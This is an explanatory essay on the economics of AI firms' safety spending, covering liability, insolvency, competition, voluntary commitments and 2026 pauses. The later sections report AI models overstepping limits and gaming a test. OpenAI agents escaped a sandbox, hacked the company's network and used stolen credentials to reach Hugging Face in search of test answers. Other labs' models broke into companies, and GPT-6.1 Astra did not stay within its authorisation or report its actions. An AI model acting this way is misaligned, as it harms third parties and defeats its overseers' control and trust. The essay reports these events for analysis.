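# Why AI Firms Spend What They Do on Safety, and How Regulation Changes Their Choices

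## What choices do AI firms face over safety, and how can their behaviour be explained?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Each decides how much staff, computing power and money to commit, and how much delay to accept, to reduce the harm its AI may do. These sacrifices are its safety investment. Economists, psychologists and sociologists have offered competing explanations of how organisations make such decisions.

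In a typical case, a model is ready but one of its safety tests is unfinished, and a rival is about to release its own model. Managers can wait for the result and risk losing customers, cut the test short, or release now and finish testing afterwards.

OpenAI has settled such questions in opposite ways. In spring 2024 its leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, and testers fitted the checks for catastrophic risk into a single week, according to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal. The company had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began. A member of the testing team told the paper that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed", and a spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners. OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version that the team had already tested if the tests turned up anything alarming.

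In September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had aimed to release the model in October, and the Wall Street Journal called the cancellation rare for a major AI company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

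### What a firm decides, and who decides it

Delay is the most visible safety investment, but firms also decide throughout the year how to divide researchers and chips between safety and the next product. The Sun Journal report noted that OpenAI announced a team in July 2023 to work on the risks of far more advanced AI, and within about a year had moved its members to other parts of the company.

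A firm also decides how long testers have to examine a model. OpenAI gave them six months with GPT-4 and, according to press accounts in TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), less than a week with a later model, o3. OpenAI replied that it had a good balance of speed and thoroughness. But the people who tested GPT-4 said they found its worrying capabilities only after two months. If that is typical, a one-week test can miss such capabilities simply because it is too short.

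On security, firms choose how well to guard a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and how tightly to confine a model during training and testing. PYMNTS reported that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in the company's internet restrictions, and that the company paused training of its most capable models. A firm that finds such a gap must also decide whom to tell and how soon.

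The last item is compliance, which means doing what the law or the firm's public commitments require. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Compliance only partly overlaps with safety investment, because a firm can file every document without reducing risk, or do valuable safety work that no rule requires.

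OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the clearest public description of who makes decisions about safety. It is the company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who answer for a missed launch can therefore overrule the safety advice. Before the GPT-4o launch, staff warned the advisory group that it would have limited time to study the test results. Governments have recently gained some say too. In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati connected this with the US government's wish to review new models before their release.

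In a university lab, the academic who runs the group usually decides about safety, within limits set by funders and review committees. In a non-profit lab, a director and a board decide. Both kinds of lab compete, even though they have no shareholders. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), mentions research institutions that falsify data to win grants and prestige. Profit alone therefore can't explain behaviour across the whole field.

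### Calculation, misjudgement and organisation

Perhaps the firm has calculated that causing harm would cost it less than preventing it. The calculation uses expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. In an invented example, cutting a test short brings in $50 million of earlier sales but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, twice the gain, so early release leaves the world worse off on average. But if the firm would only have to pay for $10 billion of the damage, its own expected loss is $10 million, and early release is profitable. The other $90 billion is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the firm and that the firm therefore leaves out of its calculation.

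Scholars call this kind of decision-maker an "amoral calculator". The standard example is the Ford Pinto, a car with a flawed design. In Vaughan's account, an internal memo compared the cost of a redesign with the cost of the expected deaths, valued at $200,000 each, and Ford went ahead with production. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) updates this idea by analysing cases where deterrence is weak and harmful misconduct is profitable. It argues that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement against both the company and its managers.

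There is less direct evidence that organisations weigh the costs and benefits of misconduct than the idea's popularity suggests. Vaughan cites Peter Grabosky's 1989 review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Companies under market pressure may well calculate more, and people who make such calculations have good reason not to write them down.

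Another explanation is that decision-makers misjudge the risk and would pay for more care if they saw it accurately. The political scientist John Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, based this view on evidence from American workplaces. Plants became safer after government inspectors imposed a penalty, but the size of the penalty made little difference. If managers had been weighing the fine against the cost of compliance, larger fines should have improved safety more. Scholz and the economist Wayne Gray suggested that the inspection drew busy managers' attention to hazards they had overlooked, and that they fixed these hazards because accidents are expensive.

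This carries over to AI firms only in part. An injury on the factory floor costs the employer money, so a manager who notices the hazard has a reason to act, whereas much of the harm from a released model would fall on strangers. Scholz also observes that firms generally discover what an innovation can earn long before anyone knows what harm it can do, which fits AI better.

The remaining explanation is that the problem lies in how the organisation works. Many people share the work, bad news doesn't pass between departments, earlier successes are taken as proof of safety, and the people who make the decisions never recognise the risk. Vaughan developed this account by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, where she found that nobody had broken a launch rule or intended harm. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which a breach of a safety norm comes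 to seem normal because no disaster has followed it.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI labs are prone to the same drift. They compare three well-documented disasters with the public record on AI companies but did not observe a lab at work, so their paper shows that the drift is plausible but does not measure it. There is a small piece of evidence from OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The company conceded in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But signals look clearer in hindsight, as OpenAI also said, and a missed warning can as easily result from misjudgement as from a fault in the organisation.

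The same difficulty arises with the two launch decisions. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders may have cared more about avoiding a week's delay than about preventing harm to others. Or they may have thought the risk was small, since even the employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass. Or setting a fixed date and hurrying the review may have become their usual way to finish a product.

The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to interpret. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI announced it the day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, at a time of new pressure on the industry to answer for its models. A calculating firm would have noticed the timing. But the Hugging Face breach was also fresh in people's memory, and the company's researchers had raised concerns that evidently reached the people in charge. A single episode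 will rarely show which explanation is right. The explanations are easier to distinguish when conditions change, because they imply different responses to a higher penalty, a vivid accident or a new reporting line.

### What the behavioural school changed

Law and economics uses the tools of economics to study legal rules, and its standard form assumes that people calculate what is best for them. Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler's *A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics* (1998) takes its statement of the premises from the economist Gary Becker: people maximise their utility, have stable preferences, and gather the best amount of information. It follows that someone tempted to break a rule will do so when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost.

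According to Scholz, early work on corporate wrongdoing also assumed that companies are fully informed, that the law defines misconduct unambiguously, that legal punishment is the main reason to comply, and that enforcement agencies detect and punish misconduct as well as their resources allow. At least the first two assumptions look doubtful for frontier AI. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it, and under OpenAI's governance framework, deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold depends partly on "a holistic judgment".

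Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler modelled and predicted behaviour as other economists do, but without assuming that people are fully rational. Their article helped to found behavioural law and economics, which studies how laws work on people who depart from rational choice in predictable ways. They grouped these departures into three kinds. Bounded rationality means that people have limited memory and computing ability, so they rely on shortcuts that err in predictable directions. For example, someone who has just seen a car accident will overestimate the chance of another. Bounded willpower means that people act against what they know to be their long-term interest, which is why some smokers pay for a programme to help them quit. Bounded self-interest means that people care about fairness as well as gain, and will give up money to punish someone who has treated them unfairly.

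They insisted that the difference could be tested. In one experiment they describe, half of a class of 44 Cornell students received tokens, each with a set cash value, and the students traded them as standard theory predicts. The experimenters then repeated this with coffee mugs. The theory predicted that about half the mugs would be traded, but only 15 per cent were, and owners asked more than twice what the other students would pay.

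The mug experiment tested students, so its results may not apply to company boards. Standard theory worked well when the students traded tokens with a fixed cash value, and a firm buying computing time is in roughly that position. A firm estimating the chance that its model will help someone make a weapon has no price to go by, so the behavioural account probably explains its choices better than standard theory does.

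Bounded willpower may also be part of the explanation. After the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future, but a year later it reportedly allowed less than a week for o3. OpenAI may have meant to keep its promise and given in when the next deadline arrived, but it is equally possible that its incentives had not changed.

The organisational explanation does not come from this school. Jolls and colleagues model individuals and mention social norms only in passing. In the same year, Vaughan complained that the rational-choice model focuses on the consequences of a decision and neglects how the people making it formed their preferences.

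### Why a larger fine may not be enough

The obvious remedy for a firm that pays little for the harm it causes is to make it pay more. Such a firm responds to the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. In the invented example, once the firm stands to pay more than $50 billion of the damage, the early release loses money and the firm will finish the test.

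Now suppose the managers believe the chance of an accident is one in a million when it is really one in a thousand. Even if they expected to pay the whole $100 billion after an accident, they would calculate an expected cost of only $100,000 and release the model. For people who misjudge probabilities, Jolls and colleagues recommend making enforcement easier to notice, for example by putting a large, bright parking ticket on the driver's window. Scholz would send inspectors to the firms most prone to error, because liability high enough to change a careless firm's behaviour makes a careful one overspend.

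Fines are least effective where the organisation itself is at fault. People who regard what they are doing as normal do not expect punishment, so they do not consider how large it might be. Vaughan thinks a fine can even do harm, because it takes money from an organisation that was already cutting corners under competitive pressure. She would still punish, for accountability and restitution, but she would also put regulators on site often and change how information moves inside the organisation. Barkett and colleagues want AI labs to have safety staff who report outside the chain of command that is under pressure to launch. Both proposals are based on explanations of what causes the problem, and neither paper tests whether its proposal works.

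Large penalties are still useful. Scholz favours regulators who overlook small breaches in return for real reductions in harm, but he thinks they also need a severe penalty in reserve, because the largest penalty an agency can credibly threaten determines its bargaining power over every firm it deals with.

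## How much would a firm spend if it counted only its own costs?

Economists who study accidents usually begin with a firm that can buy precautions. Write x for what it spends on them, p(x) for the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and H for the harm an accident would do. The expected cost to everyone, the firm included, is then

x + p(x)H

More care raises the first term and lowers the second. Efficient care is the x that minimizes their sum. At that point, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. Another dollar would reduce it by less than a dollar, so efficient care nearly always leaves some risk.

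The table describes a hypothetical developer whose work could cause an accident that does $50 billion of damage. Without precautions, the chance of an accident is 2 per cent a year. Spending $50 million a year cuts it to 1 per cent, $150 million to 0.6 per cent and $400 million to 0.4 per cent. The last two columns show the costs to a firm that can lose at most $10 billion, however much damage it does.

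| Care per year | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's expected loss | Total cost to firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $1,000m | $1,000m | $200m | $200m |
| $50m | 1% | $500m | $550m | $100m | $150m |
| $150m | 0.6% | $300m | $450m | $60m | $210m |
| $400m | 0.4% | $200m | $600m | $40m | $440m |

The firm does best by spending $50 million, although $150 million would be best for society. The extra $100 million would prevent $200 million of expected harm, but the firm would have paid for only $40 million of that harm.

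A firm that counts only its own costs would still spend some money on safety, because the first $50 million halves its chance of losing $10 billion. With less than $5 billion at stake, it would spend nothing. With more than $25 billion at stake, it would spend $150 million, the best amount for society, even though others would still bear up to half of the harm. It would reach that amount because it has only four levels of spending to choose from. If it could choose any amount, it would usually spend a little less whenever it had to pay for less than the full harm.

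The firm in this model knows p(x) and calculates correctly, so it cannot have optimism bias, the belief that one's own chance of a bad outcome is lower than the evidence warrants. Economists also assume working courts and no other market failures when they prove that liability leads to efficient care. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists the ways real markets depart from these conditions and examines which of them affect frontier AI. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so has an interest in finding problems that insurers could solve, though the company did not fund the research. The list draws mainly on economic theory and does not estimate the size of each effect.

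### When the firm could not pay for the damage

A firm is judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate everyone it might harm. Bankruptcy limits what it can lose, so it ignores the damage beyond that limit, as the $10 billion firm does.

The risk of bankruptcy can also encourage a firm to spend more on care, as the economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990. Victims of an accident can't take money that the firm has already spent on care, so a dollar of care costs a firm that the accident would bankrupt slightly less than a dollar. This discount is roughly equal to the chance of the accident, so it hardly matters for rare catastrophes. At a 1 per cent chance, it is about a cent per dollar.

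Studies of environmental liability, including one of drilling companies, found strong evidence that firms take less care when they could not pay for the damage. The 2025 article reverses Trout's earlier view that this is the main distortion in the AI industry. It tests whether each developer could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could easily survive it. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Much of their value lay in software and staff, and victims cannot seize employees, who in California are free to leave for a competitor.

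Trout's asset figures are from 2025, and Anthropic has since become far richer. Investors valued the company at about $60 billion in 2025, and Trout thought a $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt it unless it raised more money. By the end of June 2026, only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves than Anthropic, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). On 30 September it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the amended share prospectus described in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The November share sale brought in about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A $20 billion judgment would take less than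 a tenth of the September holdings and the sale proceeds combined.

Anthropic can't use all of that money to pay victims. It has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months. But if the company set aside all $69.8 billion from its September reserves, it would still have $62 billion, enough to pay for the $50 billion accident in the example.

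Trout could not tell whether OpenAI would survive a $20 billion liability, because that depended on whether its investors would put in more money or try to withdraw. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI's losses have since grown. Trout thought xAI was better protected because Elon Musk backed it. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that xAI's parent company, SpaceX, raised $75 billion from a share sale in June.

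The newer figures support Trout's conclusion for the richest developers, but only for accidents of roughly the size tested. The $20 billion figure is based on what insurers can cover, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more. A large enough disaster would make any company judgment-proof. Suppose the hypothetical accident would do $1 trillion of damage, and spending another $600 million on safety would cut its chance from 0.4 to 0.3 per cent. That would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year, so society should want the firm to spend the money. But a firm with $130 billion to lose would reduce its own expected losses by only $130 million, so it would refuse.

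Another of Trout's reasons for looking elsewhere is a gut feeling that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident. That is weak evidence, but it points to a gap in the simple model, which assumes that owners care only about the assets they have now.

### Why a firm that could pay may still spend too little

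Safety research often benefits companies that did not pay for it. Suppose a $100 million project would save each of five developers $40 million in expected losses. The project would be worth $200 million to the industry, but no single developer would fund it if the others could read the results for free. Economists call such benefits spillovers, and they find them more often with ideas and algorithms than with physical assets. A developer also has to pay for the research in advance, and it pays the same amount whether it serves a tenth of the market or all of it. Competition makes that money harder to recover because it leaves each firm with a smaller share of the market.

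Trout thinks this holds back exploratory work most, such as the search for AI designs whose safety can be proved. Firms have more reason to refine an established training method, since that improves their next product. Evidence from other industries is mixed. One study found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, as the theory predicts, but later work contradicted that finding.

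Being first can also be very valuable, because a developer that gets ahead attracts customers and investors whose money helps it stay ahead. This raises total spending on research, but whether spending on safety rises or falls depends on which kind of research helps a developer win customers. More data and computing power reliably make models more capable, while work to prevent a rare catastrophe may never attract a customer, so Trout expects the money to go to capability. Trout estimates that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue.

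In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If managers believe that, they will expect a month's delay to cost the company more than a month's sales.

Trout argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks, citing rushed tests like those before the GPT-4o launch and a survey of machine-learning researchers by Grace and colleagues. In the survey, 70 per cent wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority. When the question also mentioned everyday problems such as biased decisions, that share stayed the same, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout infers that the neglect is worst for catastrophes. But the survey measures researchers' opinions, and a company's accounts would be better evidence of what it spends.

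Fear of going out of business can make a company more careful or less. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric start from the fact that when a company fails, its owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If the main threat to the company is an accident, the prospect of that loss makes the owners more careful, sometimes more than is efficient. But if the main threat is low profits, spending on care makes failure more likely, and the owners can take even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts.

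Suppose the invented firm has $10 billion in assets, as before, and expects future profits worth $30 billion. An accident would now cost its owners $40 billion, so raising spending on care from $50 million to $150 million cuts their expected losses by $160 million, which justifies the extra $100 million. But if the extra spending also adds half a percentage point to the chance that the firm misses its targets, loses its backers and closes, it adds $150 million to the owners' expected losses. The extra care then costs them $250 million in total to save $160 million, so they go back to spending $50 million.

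Some evidence from outside AI supports this. Studies of airlines and of workplace injuries found that companies with thin profit margins were less safe. But a company short of money might cut safety for simpler reasons, such as being unable to borrow. Evans and Gilpatric also warn that their main results assume profits cluster around a single typical level, which may not hold for a firm whose new product will either be a big success or fail. Many AI companies are in this position.

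Anthropic's accounts show why a rich developer might still worry about profits. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). On top of the $895.4 billion in commitments, it may owe another $150 billion to $175 billion under deals without fixed amounts, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explained. It can leave some contracts early, including one with SpaceX, but must pay for computing power under others even if it doesn't use it, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026). Annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the spending, by Understanding AI's calculation.

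So the company could pay for a very large accident today and still be in trouble in a few years if sales disappoint. Muppidi and Hirsch found that its prospectus warns of product liability and reputational damage from catastrophic risks, and also of "intense competition". On the day the shares began trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". The test of that promise will be whether the company rushes releases after several weak quarters.

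Managers have even less reason to spend on safety because they usually run a firm for only a few years. At a 1 per cent yearly risk, someone who runs the invented firm for five years has about a 5 per cent chance of being in charge when the accident happens. Spending the extra $100 million every year would lower that chance to about 3 per cent, but it would also cut profits by $500 million over the five years, which investors would notice.

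A firm may also expect the government to rescue it. Governments struggle to convince firms that they will let an essential industry collapse, and Trout notes that American administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as essential to the economy and national security. Besides a bailout, the state might contain the damage, compensate victims, or offer the company cheap loans and generous contracts. If the invented firm has $30 billion at stake but sees a 40 per cent chance that the government would cover its loss, it will act as though only $18 billion were at stake, and its best level of safety spending will fall from $150 million to $50 million.

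How often companies get such help is uncertain. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and found that the companies responsible got little of it, though they relied on the government's emergency services. A disaster could instead turn politicians against the industry, and a firm that expects this has less reason to count on a rescue.

Public anger would also fall on competitors. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the whole American nuclear industry faced a backlash that hurt profits and slowed construction. If an AI accident cut the value of five companies by $10 billion each, the one that caused it would bear only a fifth of the $50 billion loss. Each company therefore has too little reason to protect their shared reputation, and a careless one benefits from the good name the others have earned.

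The nuclear companies responded by setting up a body to inspect one another's plants, backed by a federal regulator that could revoke licences. AI developers have an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has a long way to go before it could do the same job. The nuclear industry acted only after its disaster, so its example gives little hope that a shared reputation will make firms careful enough before one happens.

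Good intentions would not entirely solve this. Suppose ten developers each want only to benefit humanity, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases such a system is about 40 per cent, and it rises with the number of developers. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

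### Why everyday faults get fixed

AI companies still work hard on some kinds of safety. A chatbot that invents a company's refund policy annoys the people who pay for it, and they can move to a competitor. A developer wins those customers by making its models more reliable, so it would try to fix the fault even if no court ever made it pay. Trout therefore finds much less need for intervention where faults are frequent and the victims are customers.

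How much a firm spends depends on whether customers can see safety problems. Anyone can look up how often rival chatbots make things up, but a bank that builds a model into its systems may not discover a weakness for years. Where buyers can't judge safety, companies tend to provide too little of it. Competition can also produce too much, if firms selling near-identical products spend heavily on safety to take one another's customers. Studies of other products are also mixed, and some found that stricter liability did little or nothing to improve safety.

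The market does much less to protect people who never bought the product. In one of Trout's examples, a model still being tested copies itself to other computers and commits several serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The victims aren't customers, so they can't respond by cancelling a subscription. Hugging Face was in roughly that position when OpenAI's agents broke in, although the harm was far from catastrophic.

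When accidents are rare, even buyers who care about strangers can't easily tell which companies to reward for safety. A company that halves a 1 per cent yearly risk will probably have the same accident record for decades as one that does nothing. The developer's main financial reason to prevent rare harm to strangers is what the law would make it pay, so limited assets and expected rescues matter most for this kind of harm.

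### Who pays for safety along the supply chain

Many people use AI through a company that rents a model from a developer and builds its own product on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement with one developer and several competing client firms. The clients might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. These mistakes cost the agencies money through fines or lost goodwill, but the developer pays nothing for them directly.

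Events happen in a fixed order. The developer decides how much safety training to give its model, and then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency decides how much further training to pay for, and finally they compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the developer uses, and k is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general training helps less with an agency's work than the agency's own data would. The parameter β measures how quickly extra data prevents mistakes. The cost of having too little data is b, and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training.

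The developer benefits from safety only through its fees. Agencies will pay more for a safer model because it saves them money, but the developer captures only part of the saving. Suppose a round of training would save ten agencies $2 million each. If the developer can recover half of the total saving in fees, it will do the training only if the cost is below $10 million, although the developer and the agencies together would gain at any cost below $20 million. The agencies would be willing to contribute more, but each one bargains alone, after the developer has decided what to spend.

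Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies. An agency that reduces its costs through safer AI can lower its price and take customers from the others. The agency gains those customers, but the industry as a whole does not, because they have only moved from one agency to another. With five agencies selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that a small cost saving is worth 2.3 times as much to the agency that makes it as to the industry. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

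Total safety can fall with the first few extra competitors and rise later, once the developer is making most of the safety investment. With more agencies, each makes fewer sales and so gains less from lower costs. If the number of agencies rises from two to five, with the same similarity and β set to 1, each agency's target for safety data falls by about 17 per cent. But the developer has more reason to invest as it gains clients, because the same training serves them all.

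Subsidies also have to go to the right company. While the agencies still pay for their own training, they respond to a better model by training less, and total safety stays the same. A subsidy to the agencies raises safety then because it makes their extra training cheaper. Once the developer's training is so good that the agencies add nothing, only a subsidy to the developer raises safety. The government could recover some of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

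Moving existing liability from the agencies to the developer would change only the fee, because the developer would charge the agencies for the added risk. Adding new liability gives both sides more reason to invest in safety, but it also makes the business less profitable, and the second effect can outweigh the first if training can't prevent most of the accidents.

Tsoy derives these results mathematically and does not test them on real companies. They hold when client firms are similar, when none of them gains enough from AI to drive the others out, and when losses from inadequate safety training are fairly small. If the single developer faced competitors, fees would fall but safety investment would stay the same, provided that clients found it costly to switch developers.

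The most important restriction is that Tsoy considers only common, smaller errors, which become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows, and excludes catastrophic risks. Those smaller errors cost the travel agencies money, so the agencies are willing to pay for safety. If the same model helped a stranger build a weapon, the agencies would probably lose nothing, and their fees would give the developer no reason to prevent it.

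## What have AI firms promised on safety, and what have they delivered?

An economist testing those models against real developers would want to know what each developer spends on safety. Accounting rules don't require companies to list that spending separately, so the public figures come from blog posts, interviews and leaks, and they measure different things.

Much of the safety spending also serves firms' commercial interests. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by November 2026 Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security faults in its own systems and built tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. This is safety work, because a thief could do great damage with those models, but it also protects trade secrets, which a firm would guard even if it didn't care about harm to others. Training a model to follow instructions also prevents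 some accidents while pleasing paying customers. Estimates of a firm's safety budget can therefore differ, since a company that wants to report a large one can count all of this work and a critic can count none of it.

*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) estimates that a good set of pre-release tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12 per cent of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini. Wilson used the figure to argue that compulsory testing would be affordable, but acknowledged that it was rough. It also leaves out the income a firm forgoes during the weeks when a finished model is being tested. OpenAI's staff and managers disagreed about this testing time before the GPT-4o launch.

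Percentages of computing power are just as easy to misread. In August 2026 OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its models added about 20 per cent to computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* described this as 20 per cent of AI companies' resources, although the article explained that OpenAI had not committed a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers. The 20 per cent applies only to the work that the system monitors. If that work takes a third of a company's computing power, monitoring adds less than 7 per cent to the total.

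### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

OpenAI had used the same percentage in a different promise three years earlier. In July 2023, when it set up a team on the risks of far more advanced AI, it pledged to give that work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. This fixed the amount at its 2023 level, so if OpenAI's computing power then grew tenfold, the pledged amount would equal only 2 per cent of the new total. The pledge also set no yearly amounts, so an outsider could not have shown that OpenAI was behind until the four years ended.

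The team itself noticed much sooner. Unnamed sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI declined the team's requests for computing power. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and that other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Fortune. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source said that the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead the team, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

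These accounts come from people who lost an argument over scarce chips, and most research teams want more chips than they get. The team's usage records would settle the matter. Still, a named leader and several unnamed sources told much the same story, and it is what we would expect from OpenAI's financial incentives. Making the pledge cost OpenAI nothing at the time, but by the time the team asked for its chips, OpenAI could have earned money by using them elsewhere.

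Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reports that Altman later repeated the 20 per cent figure, but as a commitment to safety work in general. That promise is much easier to keep, because monitoring, pre-release testing and perhaps some reliability work could count towards it. The original pledge was for research on controlling systems that did not yet exist, and no customer was paying for that research.

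### The White House commitments of 2023

AI companies have also made promises to governments. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed on in July 2024. The companies agreed, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. Nobody set a penalty for breaking these promises or a procedure for checking them.

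In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched the 16 companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that these documents showed it had met.

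The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 per cent, equivalent to four. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero on this, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points.

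The other 11 may still have protected their models, because the scores measure disclosure and companies have good reasons not to describe their security measures. Some of the 11 hardly develop models, so the promise barely applied to them. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

The method can also make a company look better than it should. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports so that each firm would control its own score. Fortune's account of the refused computing power appeared within the period they covered, but it could not have lowered OpenAI's score. The scores are good evidence of how much each company published, but weak evidence of how much it invested in safety. They also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company may have been doing the same work before it signed.

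### How Anthropic changed its own rules

A company's safety framework is usually more specific than a promise to a government, and therefore easier to check, but the company can also rewrite it. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy has numbered levels of protection for increasingly dangerous models, and Anthropic promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, after testers found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. It had not published a definition of the fourth level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

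Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete pointed out that the original promise also covered the warning signs testers should look for. Anthropic did not mention dropping the promise in its main list of revisions, but did in a document linked from that list.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a larger commitment, its pledge to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called this the removal of a core safety commitment. According to Firstpost, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told reporters that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Within seven months Anthropic had paused some of its training anyway.

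### The pauses and delays of 2026

In between, the companies' own models carried out a series of break-ins. The best known began in an OpenAI test environment with no direct connection to the internet. Two models, one of them unreleased, escaped through a previously unknown flaw and hacked across OpenAI's corporate network to reach the internet. They then combined stolen credentials with other flaws to access internal data at Hugging Face, where they were looking for the answers to the test, according to Fortune (2026).

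Other companies soon disclosed incidents of their own. The table lists these incidents alongside the main safety decisions from the same months. Most of the incident dates come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that Claude broke into three organisations |
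| 5 August | Meta discloses that its Muse model broke into another company during a test |
| 7 August | OpenAI moves its Astra model to more secure systems |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 1 September | Anthropic discloses that it had paused some training for several weeks |
| 18 September | Google discloses that Gemini broke into three companies in May |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models until 1 October |
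| 28 September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a safety accord at the White House |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks to its next model |

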